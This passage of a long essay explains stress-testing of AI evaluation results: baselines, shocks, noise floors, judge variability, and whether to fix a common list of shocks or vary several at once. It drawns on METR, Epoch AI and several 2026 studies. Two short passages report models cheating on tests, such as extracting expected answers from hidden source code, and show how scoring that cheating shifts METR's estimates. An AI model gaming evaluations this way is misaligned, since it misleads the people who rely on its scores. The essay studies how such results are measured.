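# Standardised stress-test reports for AI evaluations and what they miss

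## What an evaluation result assumes

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system tasks, record what it does and score the results. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare models, and government institutes rely on them to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Each score also depends on choices separate from the model itself, such as how long the model may work, which software runs it and who grades the answers. A stress-test report would show how much the score changes when the evaluator varies those choices by agreed amounts from a declared starting point.

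No accepted standard exists for stress-test reports on AI evaluations, only partial practices in AI testing, several proposals, and a format that supervisors use for banks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July that excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

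### From task to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted results in the field, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model has a predicted success rate of, say, 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure in enough detail to trace it from the tasks to the published number. Every step introduces an assumption on which the result depends. An assumption here is a choice or belief about the test, not a property of the AI system.

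METR draws its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it prefers self-contained ones that a program can score. Applying its results to office work in general assumes that these tasks are representative, which they may not be. In January, one of the main developers of the time-horizon method, writing for METR (2026), put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. The choice of tasks also matters within software. In the same month, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different test software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to random noise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the tasks again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities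 are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks take humans far longer and are more open-ended.

Using a task set also assumes that the tasks work. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many AI evaluations, reports that 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, had errors, as did 40% in the hardest tier.

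Someone then has to write the prompt, the written instructions for the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark (a standard test set) of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library uses a different prompt, and across the four there are three different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

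The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. METR tries candidate scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, picks one and repairs failures that look accidental. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test records, defines an agent as a model and scaffold together, so a score describes the pair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the scaffold itself retried failed calls, removed duplicates and assembled the final answer. A rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8 there, and two leading models scored 97.5. The machine running the test can also affect the result. Anthropic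 points out that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Each METR run has a token budget, which limits how many word fragments the model may process and produce on a task. METR checks afterwards whether the budget was large enough. The model also makes six independent attempts at every task, and its score depends a good deal on how METR combines them. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging the attempts gives partial credit for the tasks with mixed results, while a rule that accepts any one success in six would give full credit.

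A judge then grades the outputs. The judge is a person or, more often, a language model, though METR's tasks mostly use a program. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a case in which the grading step produced the reported gap between two scaffolds. HAL, a public leaderboard, ran the same models under both scaffolds on a customer-service test in which an agent changes airline reservations. On the tasks that involve the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than the purpose-built one. But the grading code ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. It had graded 98% of the purpose-built scaffold's conversations and 51% of the other's, and the leaderboard stored the ungraded ones as failures. Liu graded the general-purpose scaffold's remaining conversations under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any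 agent. That scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied. The original ranking depended on the assumption that ungraded conversations had failed, which could not be seen from the published score.

Models sometimes cheat, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, has several people review them, and counts cheating as failure under its standard rule. It could instead count these runs as successes or discard them.

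The last two assumptions concern how METR converts passes and failures into hours. METR pays professionals to do the same tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. According to the January note on the method's limits, the arithmetic mean would raise those averages by about 25%, and top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the others. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates human time to the model's chance of success, and takes the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Fitting a different curve to the same runs can give a different result.

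Outsiders can seldom see all the choices behind an evaluation result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that experimenters often make these choices implicitly and that many of them have no principled default. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of published papers, the highest-scoring agent benchmark paper still omitted the random seed, the evaluation date and the software that ran the open models.

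### Baselines, shocks and adverse directions

The baseline is the full set of assumptions used to produce the headline result. A shock is a stated change to one or more of these assumptions, after which the evaluator recomputes the result. A one-directional shock moves one assumption in one direction and leaves the rest at the baseline, such as doubling the tokens while keeping the same tasks, scaffold and judge. A multi-parameter shock changes two or more assumptions together, such as doubling the tokens and using a new scaffold. Some shocks require new runs, which cost money, while others, such as a different rule for cheating, only require recalculating the result from stored runs.

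A shock's effect means little without the noise floor, which is how much the result varies when the same test is repeated unchanged. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one open model on the 198 science questions and got averages between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs of a single, unchanged setup varied by about as much. On a test that small, a six-point effect from a new prompt could be chance.

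Which shocks deserve attention depends on the claim, because the adverse direction is the one that counts against it. Suppose one person cites a test as evidence that a model can break into a company network unaided, and another cites it as evidence that the model cannot. Tripling the token budget is favourable to the first claim, since extra room to work usually helps the model. It is adverse to the second, which a single success at the larger budget would refute. A stricter judge that no longer counts partial break-ins is adverse to the first claim and favourable to the second. A report that tests only a stricter judge would therefore look severe to the first person and lenient to the second.

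The claim "the model can do X" is easier to stress-test than "the model cannot do X". The first often has a natural worst case, because an evaluator can allow only one attempt and exclude every run in which the model cheated. The second has none, because somebody may always find a better prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that evaluators who use weak prompts, tools or scaffolds may badly underestimate a model. Better ones can bring gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

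Prompts are also hard to stress-test because nobody may know beforehand which change will weaken the claim. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared two common prompt styles on a set of science questions. Switching from one style to the other raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. Those models are old, and Epoch AI finds that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though it can still matter on agent tests. When the direction of the effect is uncertain, the evaluator has to run several wordings and see which one weakens the claim.

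### Confidence intervals and robustness benchmarks

A confidence interval around a score covers sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator drew fresh tasks and runs of the same kind and kept every assumption fixed. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling its task families, tasks and runs many times. Every resample uses the same scaffold and cheating rule. Unlike a stress test, the intervals therefore don't show how the score would change if those were different.

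In the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when the cheating runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The last two estimates lie outside the first one's interval, although only the scoring had changed. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It nevertheless judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Because this is a claim about what the model cannot do, the adverse shock is to count cheating as success, which raises the estimate of its ability.

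The interval around a score also depends on an assumption about which questions the score covers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one measure but not the other.

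A robustness benchmark is easy to confuse with a stress test because both change something and score the system again. The benchmark changes the system's input. *AgentPerturb* (2026), for example, pairs each undisturbed run of an agent with runs under disturbances from twelve families, and keeps the scaffold, retry policy and grader the same. A large drop in score shows that the agent copes badly with disturbance. A shock in a stress test instead changes the evaluator's assumptions, so a large drop after a change of judge shows that the published result depends on which judge was used.

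Rephrasing prompts can test either a system's robustness or an assumption behind the evaluation, depending on the claim. In the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using the original wording and twenty rephrasings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 percentage points above or below the average over rephrasings, depending on the model and task. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower over the rephrasings. Deviations were generally smaller for GPT-4.1. Rephrasing tests the system's robustness if the claim is that it serves customers who phrase things in many ways. But if the claim is that one model reasons about causes better than another, the wording was the evaluator's choice,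 and changing it is a shock to the evaluation.

### One set of answers, several estimates

Jo and Wilson's main argument concerns what a score measures in the first place. Ordinary scoring, they point out, follows classical test theory, in which the observed score on a question is a true score plus random error:

φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

The errors have mean zero, so an average over many questions cancels them. For AI systems Jo and Wilson propose a longer equation:

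φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as temperature, and g(c) the effect of context such as standing instructions to the model. These effects are systematic, so an evaluator who uses one wording, one setting and one context measures the true score plus all three effects, and asking more questions of the same kind will not remove them. Applying a shock means changing x, h or c and observing how φ changes. The equation adds the effects and has no term for an interaction, which is the part of a joint shock's effect that the separate effects do not predict.

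They then analysed the same models' answers under four theories of capability. Classical test theory averages the scores. Item response theory estimates a hidden ability, θ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on ability, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A cognitive diagnostic model breaks capability into skills and, in the version they used, requires all the relevant skills for a correct answer. In a Bayesian network, some skills can also depend on others.

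The estimates differed between methods. One of the AI models tested was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because the word questions were harder. In the diagnostic model, poor film recommendations could only be explained by weak social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain the same errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

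Rankings under the first two theories mostly agreed, and the models were small. The choice of theory therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is better, but the answer to whether a model has a particular skill depends on a diagram the evaluator drew. Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are quick engineering tools and need no theory. They accept such use, but respond that it still commits the evaluator to a view of what is signal and what is noise, and that people reuse scores far from their original setting. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators declare, among other things, what they held fixed and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. The card does not standardise how much to change, so two evaluators could both complete it and test quite different changes.

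People disagree about what evaluators should publish about these assumptions. Some favour a short, standard list of single shocks, so that readers can compare reports. Others think evaluators should vary several assumptions at once, because assumptions interact. A third group would replace chosen shocks with curves showing how the result changes with the size of the shock, and would also report the breaking point, the smallest shock that reverses the conclusion. A fourth group thinks no fixed report is enough for a system that can react to the test, and that some of the evidence has to come from outside the test.

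## The case for a short, fixed list of shocks

The simplest way to report on assumptions is for evaluators to agree, before testing anything, on a short list of shocks and the size of each. Everyone who publishes a result then reports how those shocks affect it. No agreed list is in use, so the evidence for one comes from experiments that did something similar.

### Why agree beforehand

Suppose two laboratories each report 60% on the same coding test. One replaces the judge and loses two points, and the other halves the token budget and loses nine. A reader can't tell which result is more fragile, because neither laboratory ran the other's shock. With a common list, each laboratory would have run both shocks. The list would have to fix the end point of each shock as well as its size, since doubling a token budget takes one evaluator from one million tokens to two million and another from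 ten million to twenty million.

In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) show how a fixed set of alterations makes it possible to compare models. MAWILE is a tool for auditing language models that work as judges. It alters the judge's prompt, its rubric (the scoring guide), the question or the answer, and records whether the verdict changes. For each of three datasets, the researchers tested three judges with the same set of alterations. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, alterations that should have made no difference changed about 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts and under 3% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. On Search Arena, where the judge picks the better of two answers, they changed about 8% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 14 to 16% of Gemma's. If each judge had faced different alterations, we could learn little about the judges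 from these figures.

A fixed list also limits an evaluator's freedom to choose which results to report after seeing them. Someone who tries ten variations and publishes only the three mildest misleads the reader, even if every published result is accurate. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three small open models on five benchmarks related to safety and bias, varying the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. Four of the benchmarks had 48 combinations of these settings each, and the fifth had 12. On every benchmark, changing only the combination could reverse which of two models scored higher. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, an evaluator could obtain all six possible rankings of the three models. Five of the six were still available without the two more unusual settings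 (a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and highly random output), so an evaluator could have made any of the three models come first using ordinary settings. The models have between seven and nine billion parameters and ran in a compressed format for consumer hardware, so stronger models may be less sensitive to these choices.

A short, fixed list also requires fewer runs. Testing six assumptions one at a time, with one alternative for each, takes seven setups including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 64. Repeating each setup once to measure noise doubles these to 14 and 128 runs. Each further assumption then adds two runs to the list, but doubles the number needed to test every combination.

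A procurement officer or a minister's adviser can read a table with five rows. They need to know what the evaluator changed, how far the score moved and whether the claim still holds. Because the list is fixed, they can look for the same rows in the next report.

### The report, field by field

The layout below is a construction for illustration, and every number in it is invented. No institution has adopted it.

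The report opens with the **claim**, worded so that it can be proved false by a score: "Model M solves fewer than half of these 200 network-intrusion tasks." For this claim, a shock is adverse if it raises the score. The claim covers only these 200 tasks. A claim about intrusion tasks in general would need a confidence interval to account for the choice of tasks, and the 95% interval for a score of 45% on 200 tasks reaches about 52%, which is more than half.

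The **baseline** comes next, in enough detail for someone else to rerun it: the model version, the scaffold, the exact prompt, two million tokens per task, one attempt per task and a program as judge. The baseline score is 38%, or 76 tasks.

The noise floor comes from running the baseline again with nothing changed. Each shock has a row with its size, the reason for that size, the change in the total, the number of tasks whose outcome changed, and a verdict on the claim.

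| Run | Reason for the size | Score | Change in total | Tasks that changed outcome | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 38% | | | Yes |
| Unchanged rerun | Measures the noise floor | 39% | +1 | 18 (10 gained, 8 lost) | Yes |
| Six million tokens instead of two | What a determined user could afford | 45% | +7 | 26 (20 gained, 6 lost) | Yes |
| Different scaffold | The best public scaffold for such tasks | 43% | +5 | 38 (24 gained, 14 lost) | Yes |
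| Different prompt | The other wording in common use | 40% | +2 | 22 (13 gained, 9 lost) | Yes |

The column for reasons stops an evaluator from choosing a token budget of 2.1 million and calling the result robust. The column for individual tasks shows that the new scaffold changed the outcome of more tasks than the extra tokens did, even though it moved the score less. This matters to anyone who wants to know which systems the model can break into. The new prompt barely differs from the rerun on either measure, so its two-point change in score may be chance.

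The claim holds under each shock alone, but adding all three effects to the baseline gives a score of 38 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 52%, which is above the limit. Nobody in the example has run the three changes together, so 52% is only a warning. It also assumes that the effects add, which advocates of joint variation dispute. A sensible table would still include the sum in its last line, marked as untested. Otherwise, a hurried reader would see a column of yeses and conclude that the claim is safe.

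### Noise floors in practice

Most published scores come without the second row of that table. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much a reader can miss without it. Yorke took 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. She kept the answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, the same and changed only the judge's instructions.

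GPT-4.1 was the judge. Yorke varied three parts of its instructions:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which cover helpfulness, relevance and errors among other things, or a version that puts accuracy first.
- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict label.
- The instructions either left out any description of the task or described it as coding assistance.

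Combining these gives eight setups. Yorke ran each one twice and the default a third time, for a total of 17 runs, all on one day in October 2026. She used a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, the setting that should make the output most repeatable.

The judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and gave a verdict for each order on a five-step scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour GPT-4.1 mini. Yorke averaged the two verdicts, counting a positive average as a win, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The total expresses the averages on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither model is ahead.

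Three runs of the same default setup gave similar totals (52.82, 54.02 and 53.50), but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between win, loss and tie from one run to another. The totals stayed close because these changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete verdicts (about 26%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

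A noise floor this high makes raw counts of changed outcomes misleading. The accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, but much of that would have happened on a rerun anyway. Yorke therefore reports an excess over test-retest disagreement, which is the share of outcomes that change when the same setup runs again. If D(A, B) is the share of prompts on which a run of setup A and a run of setup B disagree, then

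excess = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

The reason for subtracting the average of both setups' noise becomes clear for a single prompt. Let pₖ be the probability that setup A gives outcome k (win, loss or tie) and qₖ the same for setup B. If runs are independent, two runs of A disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖ², two runs of B with probability 1 − Σqₖ², and a run of each with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. Putting these into the formula leaves

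½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The excess disagreement is zero when both setups give the prompt the same chances of each outcome, and positive otherwise. For example, a prompt might be a win half the time and a tie half the time under setup A, but always a tie under setup B. Results from A and B then differ in half of all comparisons. Two runs of A differ half the time and two runs of B never do, an average of 0.25, so the excess is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Part of this excess comes from B being more consistent. Yorke reasonably counts that as an effect of changing the instructions, but readers should know that the measure includes it.

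| Change from the default setup | Change in total | Outcomes changed | Average rerun disagreement of the two setups | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy-first criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

The label-only setup was the one change of the three that clearly moved the total. It also changed the most individual outcomes, largely because ties rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. This setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so we can't attribute the effect to the missing reasoning alone. The accuracy-first criteria left the total about where it was, with an interval from −1.90 to +0.95, but changed noticeably more verdicts than a rerun does.

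In May, Yorke had also replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The total moved by only 0.18 points, so a report that gave only the total would have shown almost no effect. But 38.3% of outcomes changed, 19 percentage points more than when she repeated the default setup in August. The two models ran through different code with different settings, so the comparison reflects a change in the whole judging system, not only the model, and it rests on a single Gemini run.

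The unstable verdicts mostly cancel out when they are used to decide which of the two models is better overall. They matter more when developers use them to train a model on preferred answers or to flag individual answers for a safety review, because a fifth of the labels may change on a rerun. Rankings can also change when models are close together. With Arena-Hard's own scoring and its published results for 27 other models, the three identical runs put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place.

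Yorke's 21.2% is specific to her default setup and the models she compared. She chose two models that were nearly even, so many prompts were close calls. When the default setup had given a prompt an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, against around 5% for prompts with the clearest winners. She cites a concurrent study by Ayyagari in which four judges, rerun ten times each, changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts. Her own label-only setups changed between 2.0% and 7.0%. The scoring rule also matters, since treating an average of half a point as a tie lowers the default setup's figure to 19.3%. An evaluator therefore can't use a noise floor from somebody else's test, or even from another setup in the same test.

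A low noise floor does not make the shocks unnecessary, because a judge can be very consistent and still depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Gemma 3 4B, whose verdicts on Search Arena were easy to change, altered only 0.3 to 0.4% of them when Hassell and colleagues repeated the test unchanged.

Yorke recommends that evaluators who rely on individual verdicts choose a small set of plausible alternative setups in advance and run them alongside the main one. She says they should publish which setups they tested, the change in the total and the share of changed outcomes for each, and the same two figures for an unchanged repeat of every setup. This is close to the layout above, except that Yorke lets each evaluator choose the set, so two reports could both follow her advice and share no shocks. Her evidence covers only one benchmark, one pair of models and mainly one judge. It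 includes almost no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it shows how much they change but not which are right.

### What existing guidance asks for

Official guidance on evaluations has grown quickly in 2026. Nearly all of it concerns disclosure, repetition and statistical uncertainty, and none of the main documents lists shocks that evaluators must run.

The American draft, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary guidance for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. NIST released it on January 30, 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early October. The NIST centre that wrote it has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

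The NIST AI 800-2 draft comes nearer to stress testing than a bare list of settings would. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft discusses sensitivity analyses, suggests reporting individual items alongside totals, and warns that prompt format can introduce variation that the statistical analysis doesn't cover. The draft treats the number of repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs with five runs per task, ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also want reports to state how much each task's outcome varies between runs and how performance changes when the evaluator rewords instructions, reorders data fields or makes a tool fail.

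Most of those disturbances test the agent's robustness, but one of the Princeton findings concerns the evaluator's assumption that the answer key is correct. A customer-service benchmark had errors in its key, so an agent that was rightly confident could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only the tasks they had verified, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. Rescoring without the doubtful tasks requires no new runs, so it would be easy to add to any standard list.

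*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends several trials per item, a statement of uncertainty, and a record of the settings, including which company served the model and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends checking a language-model judge against human graders on a sample, but evaluators only "may also consider" using more than one judge. The document describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve the planned experiments, and draft the report, before they get access to the model. A list of shocks would fit easily into such a plan.

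Evaluators who follow this guidance will already have run many variations. While tuning prompts and settings, they are supposed to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Those records resemble a stress test but can't replace one, because evaluators choose each change in the hope of a better result and try it on a tuning set, separate from the questions used for the final score.

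*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should at a minimum state the test's purpose, the method, the exact system and settings, the result's limits and statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. For errors that run consistently in one direction, such as those of a biased judge, ISED suggests that people check some of the outputs and that evaluators disclose the extent of these checks.

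ISED also warns that rigid report formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation, though it expects templates to spread and links to one from the American centre. In August, NIST (2026) published the newest American draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which it wants organisations to adapt to their own uses. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

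Researchers have also published disclosure templates, including Li and colleagues' GRID card and Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card. These let a specialist see what the evaluator assumed, but to find out which assumptions matter, the specialist must rerun the test, which takes money and access to the model. With a list of shocks, the evaluator, who already has both, does that work instead.

### How a small shock can reassure

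Agreeing on which assumptions to shock does little good if the shocks are tiny. AgentPulse, a ranking of 50 AI agents by Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, illustrates the problem with an assumption that is very easy to vary. The ranking combines four factors, with weights that add up to 1:

score = 0.35 × benchmarks + 0.25 × adoption + 0.20 × sentiment + 0.20 × ecosystem

Adoption covers measures such as downloads and installations, sentiment covers what people write about the agent online, and ecosystem reflects how well its developers maintain it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by judgement, as a starting point, and did not derive them from data.

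Changing each weight by ten percentage points in either direction, and adjusting the others in proportion, moved no agent by more than one place in the ranking. A stress-test report would show this as a row of small numbers with a reassuring verdict.

They also removed whole factors. Eleven of the agents had published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems. For these, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the combined ranking and the programming scores, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.03 with all four factors. It rose to 0.57 without adoption and to 0.42 without sentiment, and fell to −0.33 without the benchmark factor. So the weights strongly affect what the ranking represents, at least for these agents.

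The two tests measure different things, since one counts places gained or lost and the other compares the ranking with an outside score. Gao and colleagues also point out that the eleven agents are a peculiar group, because some of the most capable are closed products with no visible adoption data. Even so, the comparison shows that the ten-point shock is too small. People who disagree about this ranking are unlikely to be arguing over whether adoption deserves a weight of 25% or 15%. A buyer who wants the agent that writes the best code may think popularity deserves no weight at all, and a ten-point shock doesn't test that view.

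The size of a shock should therefore be based on the range of positions that informed people hold. For the weights, that range includes zero. For prompts, it might include the defaults of popular code libraries. Round numbers such as ten points or 10% aren't based on anything outside the report, even though they seem neutral.

The wording of a shock needs the same care as its size. Hassell and colleagues had two language models write the alterations for their audits. For changes that should leave the verdict alone, the rate of changed verdicts differed by only half a point on average depending on which model wrote them. For deliberate damage to an answer, the share that the judges noticed differed by 7.5 points. A list that calls for "a slightly worse answer" would therefore produce different shocks in different laboratories unless it supplied the text.

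### Choosing the list is itself a judgement

Whoever writes the list also decides which weaknesses a report can reveal. A list of changes to the judge would reveal almost nothing about METR's time horizons, since a program grades most of METR's tasks, and a list of token budgets would miss everything Yorke found. A laboratory could then pass every shock on the list and advertise that it had, even though its result depended on an assumption nobody had thought to test.

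This objection is serious, but it applies to every report on assumptions, including one in which evaluators pick their own variations. A fixed list at least lets others dispute the choice of shocks before anyone knows whom the results will favour. The choice can also follow a stated rule. Li and colleagues admitted a setting only if they could trace it to the defaults of a benchmark or of testing software, or to earlier research on such variations. They time-stamped the rule and disclosed the decisions they made after seeing the results, such as which pairs of models to highlight. They don't claim that their settings are a representative sample of what evaluators do.

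Such a rule has its own bias, because it admits only choices that somebody has already made. A scaffold that appeared last week has no record of use, yet it may be the most important shock for testing a claim that a model can't do something. Evaluators can also disagree about borderline cases. The largest effect in Yorke's experiment came from a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning. A critic could argue for removing that row because no careful evaluator would use such a judge. Removing it would reduce her headline finding about instructions from 28.2 points to 6.7.

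Some tailoring is unavoidable. In the MT-Bench audit, MAWILE's planning software left out changes to answer length because the rubric rewards depth, so a longer answer could deserve a higher score. On a test with short factual answers, the same change would be fair. A common list would also have to specify only the assumption and the size of each shock, since the direction depends on the claim being tested.

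The most defensible arrangement is probably a core of perhaps four or five shocks that everyone runs, plus a few that the evaluator adds for the particular claim and declares before testing. Readers would compare reports on the core and judge the additions on their merits. The core should include an unchanged repeat of every setup, a rescoring without doubtful tasks and a second judge wherever a language model does the grading. Someone would have to revise the core as scaffolds and budgets change, though each revision makes older reports harder to compare with newer ones. If the list stays the same for years, people may prepare for the shocks they know are coming, a problem familiar from bank supervision.

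## The case for changing several assumptions at once

Testing one change at a time can't show what happens when two assumptions change together. The 52% in the invented report above is the sum of three separate effects, which is correct only if none of the changes alters the effect of another. Advocates of joint variation would run the combinations and measure their effects directly.

### When two shocks do more than their sum

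Let f(a, b) be the score on a test, where a is 1 if the evaluator has applied one shock and 0 if not, and b does the same for another shock. The baseline score is f(0,0). The interaction between the shocks is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two shocks is the change they cause together minus the sum of the changes each causes alone. It is zero when the separate changes add up exactly to the joint change.

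In the following invented example, a model tries to break into computer networks. One shock gives it a scaffold with a network scanner, and the other triples its token budget.

| | Two million tokens | Six million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 20% | 20% |
| Scaffold with scanner | 20% | 60% |

The scanner alone doesn't help because it prints so much text that the model runs out of tokens before it can use the results. Extra tokens alone don't help because the model has no good use for them with the old scaffold. Either shock alone leaves the score at 20%, but the two together raise it to 60%, so the interaction is 60 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 40 points. A reader who saw only the single shocks might conclude that the model solves a fifth of the tasks under any reasonable test.

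Interactions can also be negative. If extra tokens and a better scaffold help with the same tasks, their combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains, and the 52% in the invented report would be too high.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each of two shocks doubles a score of 10%, and together they raise it to 40%. The interaction is 10 percentage points, because adding the separate effects would give only 30%. In ratios there is no interaction, because two doublings give 40%. An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results. Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the formula combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the interaction is about 1.4 times the error in a single effect.

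### What single changes leave unexplored

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*, used geometry to show how few of the possible combinations of assumptions an analyst covers by changing one at a time. If each assumption is placed on a scale from 0 to 1, with the baseline in the middle, the possible settings of three assumptions fill a cube, and those of k assumptions fill a k-dimensional cube. An analyst who changes one assumption at a time moves from the centre straight towards a face, so every setting they try is within ½ of the centre, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The corners, where all the assumptions take extreme values together, are √k/2 from the centre and lie outside the ball.

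The ball fills this share of the cube, where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions:

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

The ball fills 79% of the cube of possible settings for two assumptions, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. The settings tried cover even less, because they lie on a few lines inside the ball.

The baseline of an AI evaluation often sits at a corner of the range of assumptions being tested, not at its centre, because each shock moves an assumption in only one direction. Applying the shocks one at a time leaves many combinations untested. With three shocks, the baseline and the single changes cover four of the eight combinations, and with ten shocks they cover 11 of 1,024.

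The number of untested combinations of assumptions doesn't show whether any of them would produce a surprising score. If the effects of the individual changes add, the 11 scores are enough to predict the other 1,013. Many combinations may also be ones that nobody would use.

The title of a recent paper on a related problem, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, might seem to support joint shocks, but its main theorem doesn't. The researchers study tests that change a system's input and check whether the output responds. In their example, a model watches a video of a falling droplet and estimates its speed. It needs the distance the droplet travels in pixels, the scale of a ruler in the picture and the frame rate. They assume that the answer has the form

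answer = κ × v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × v₃^θ₃

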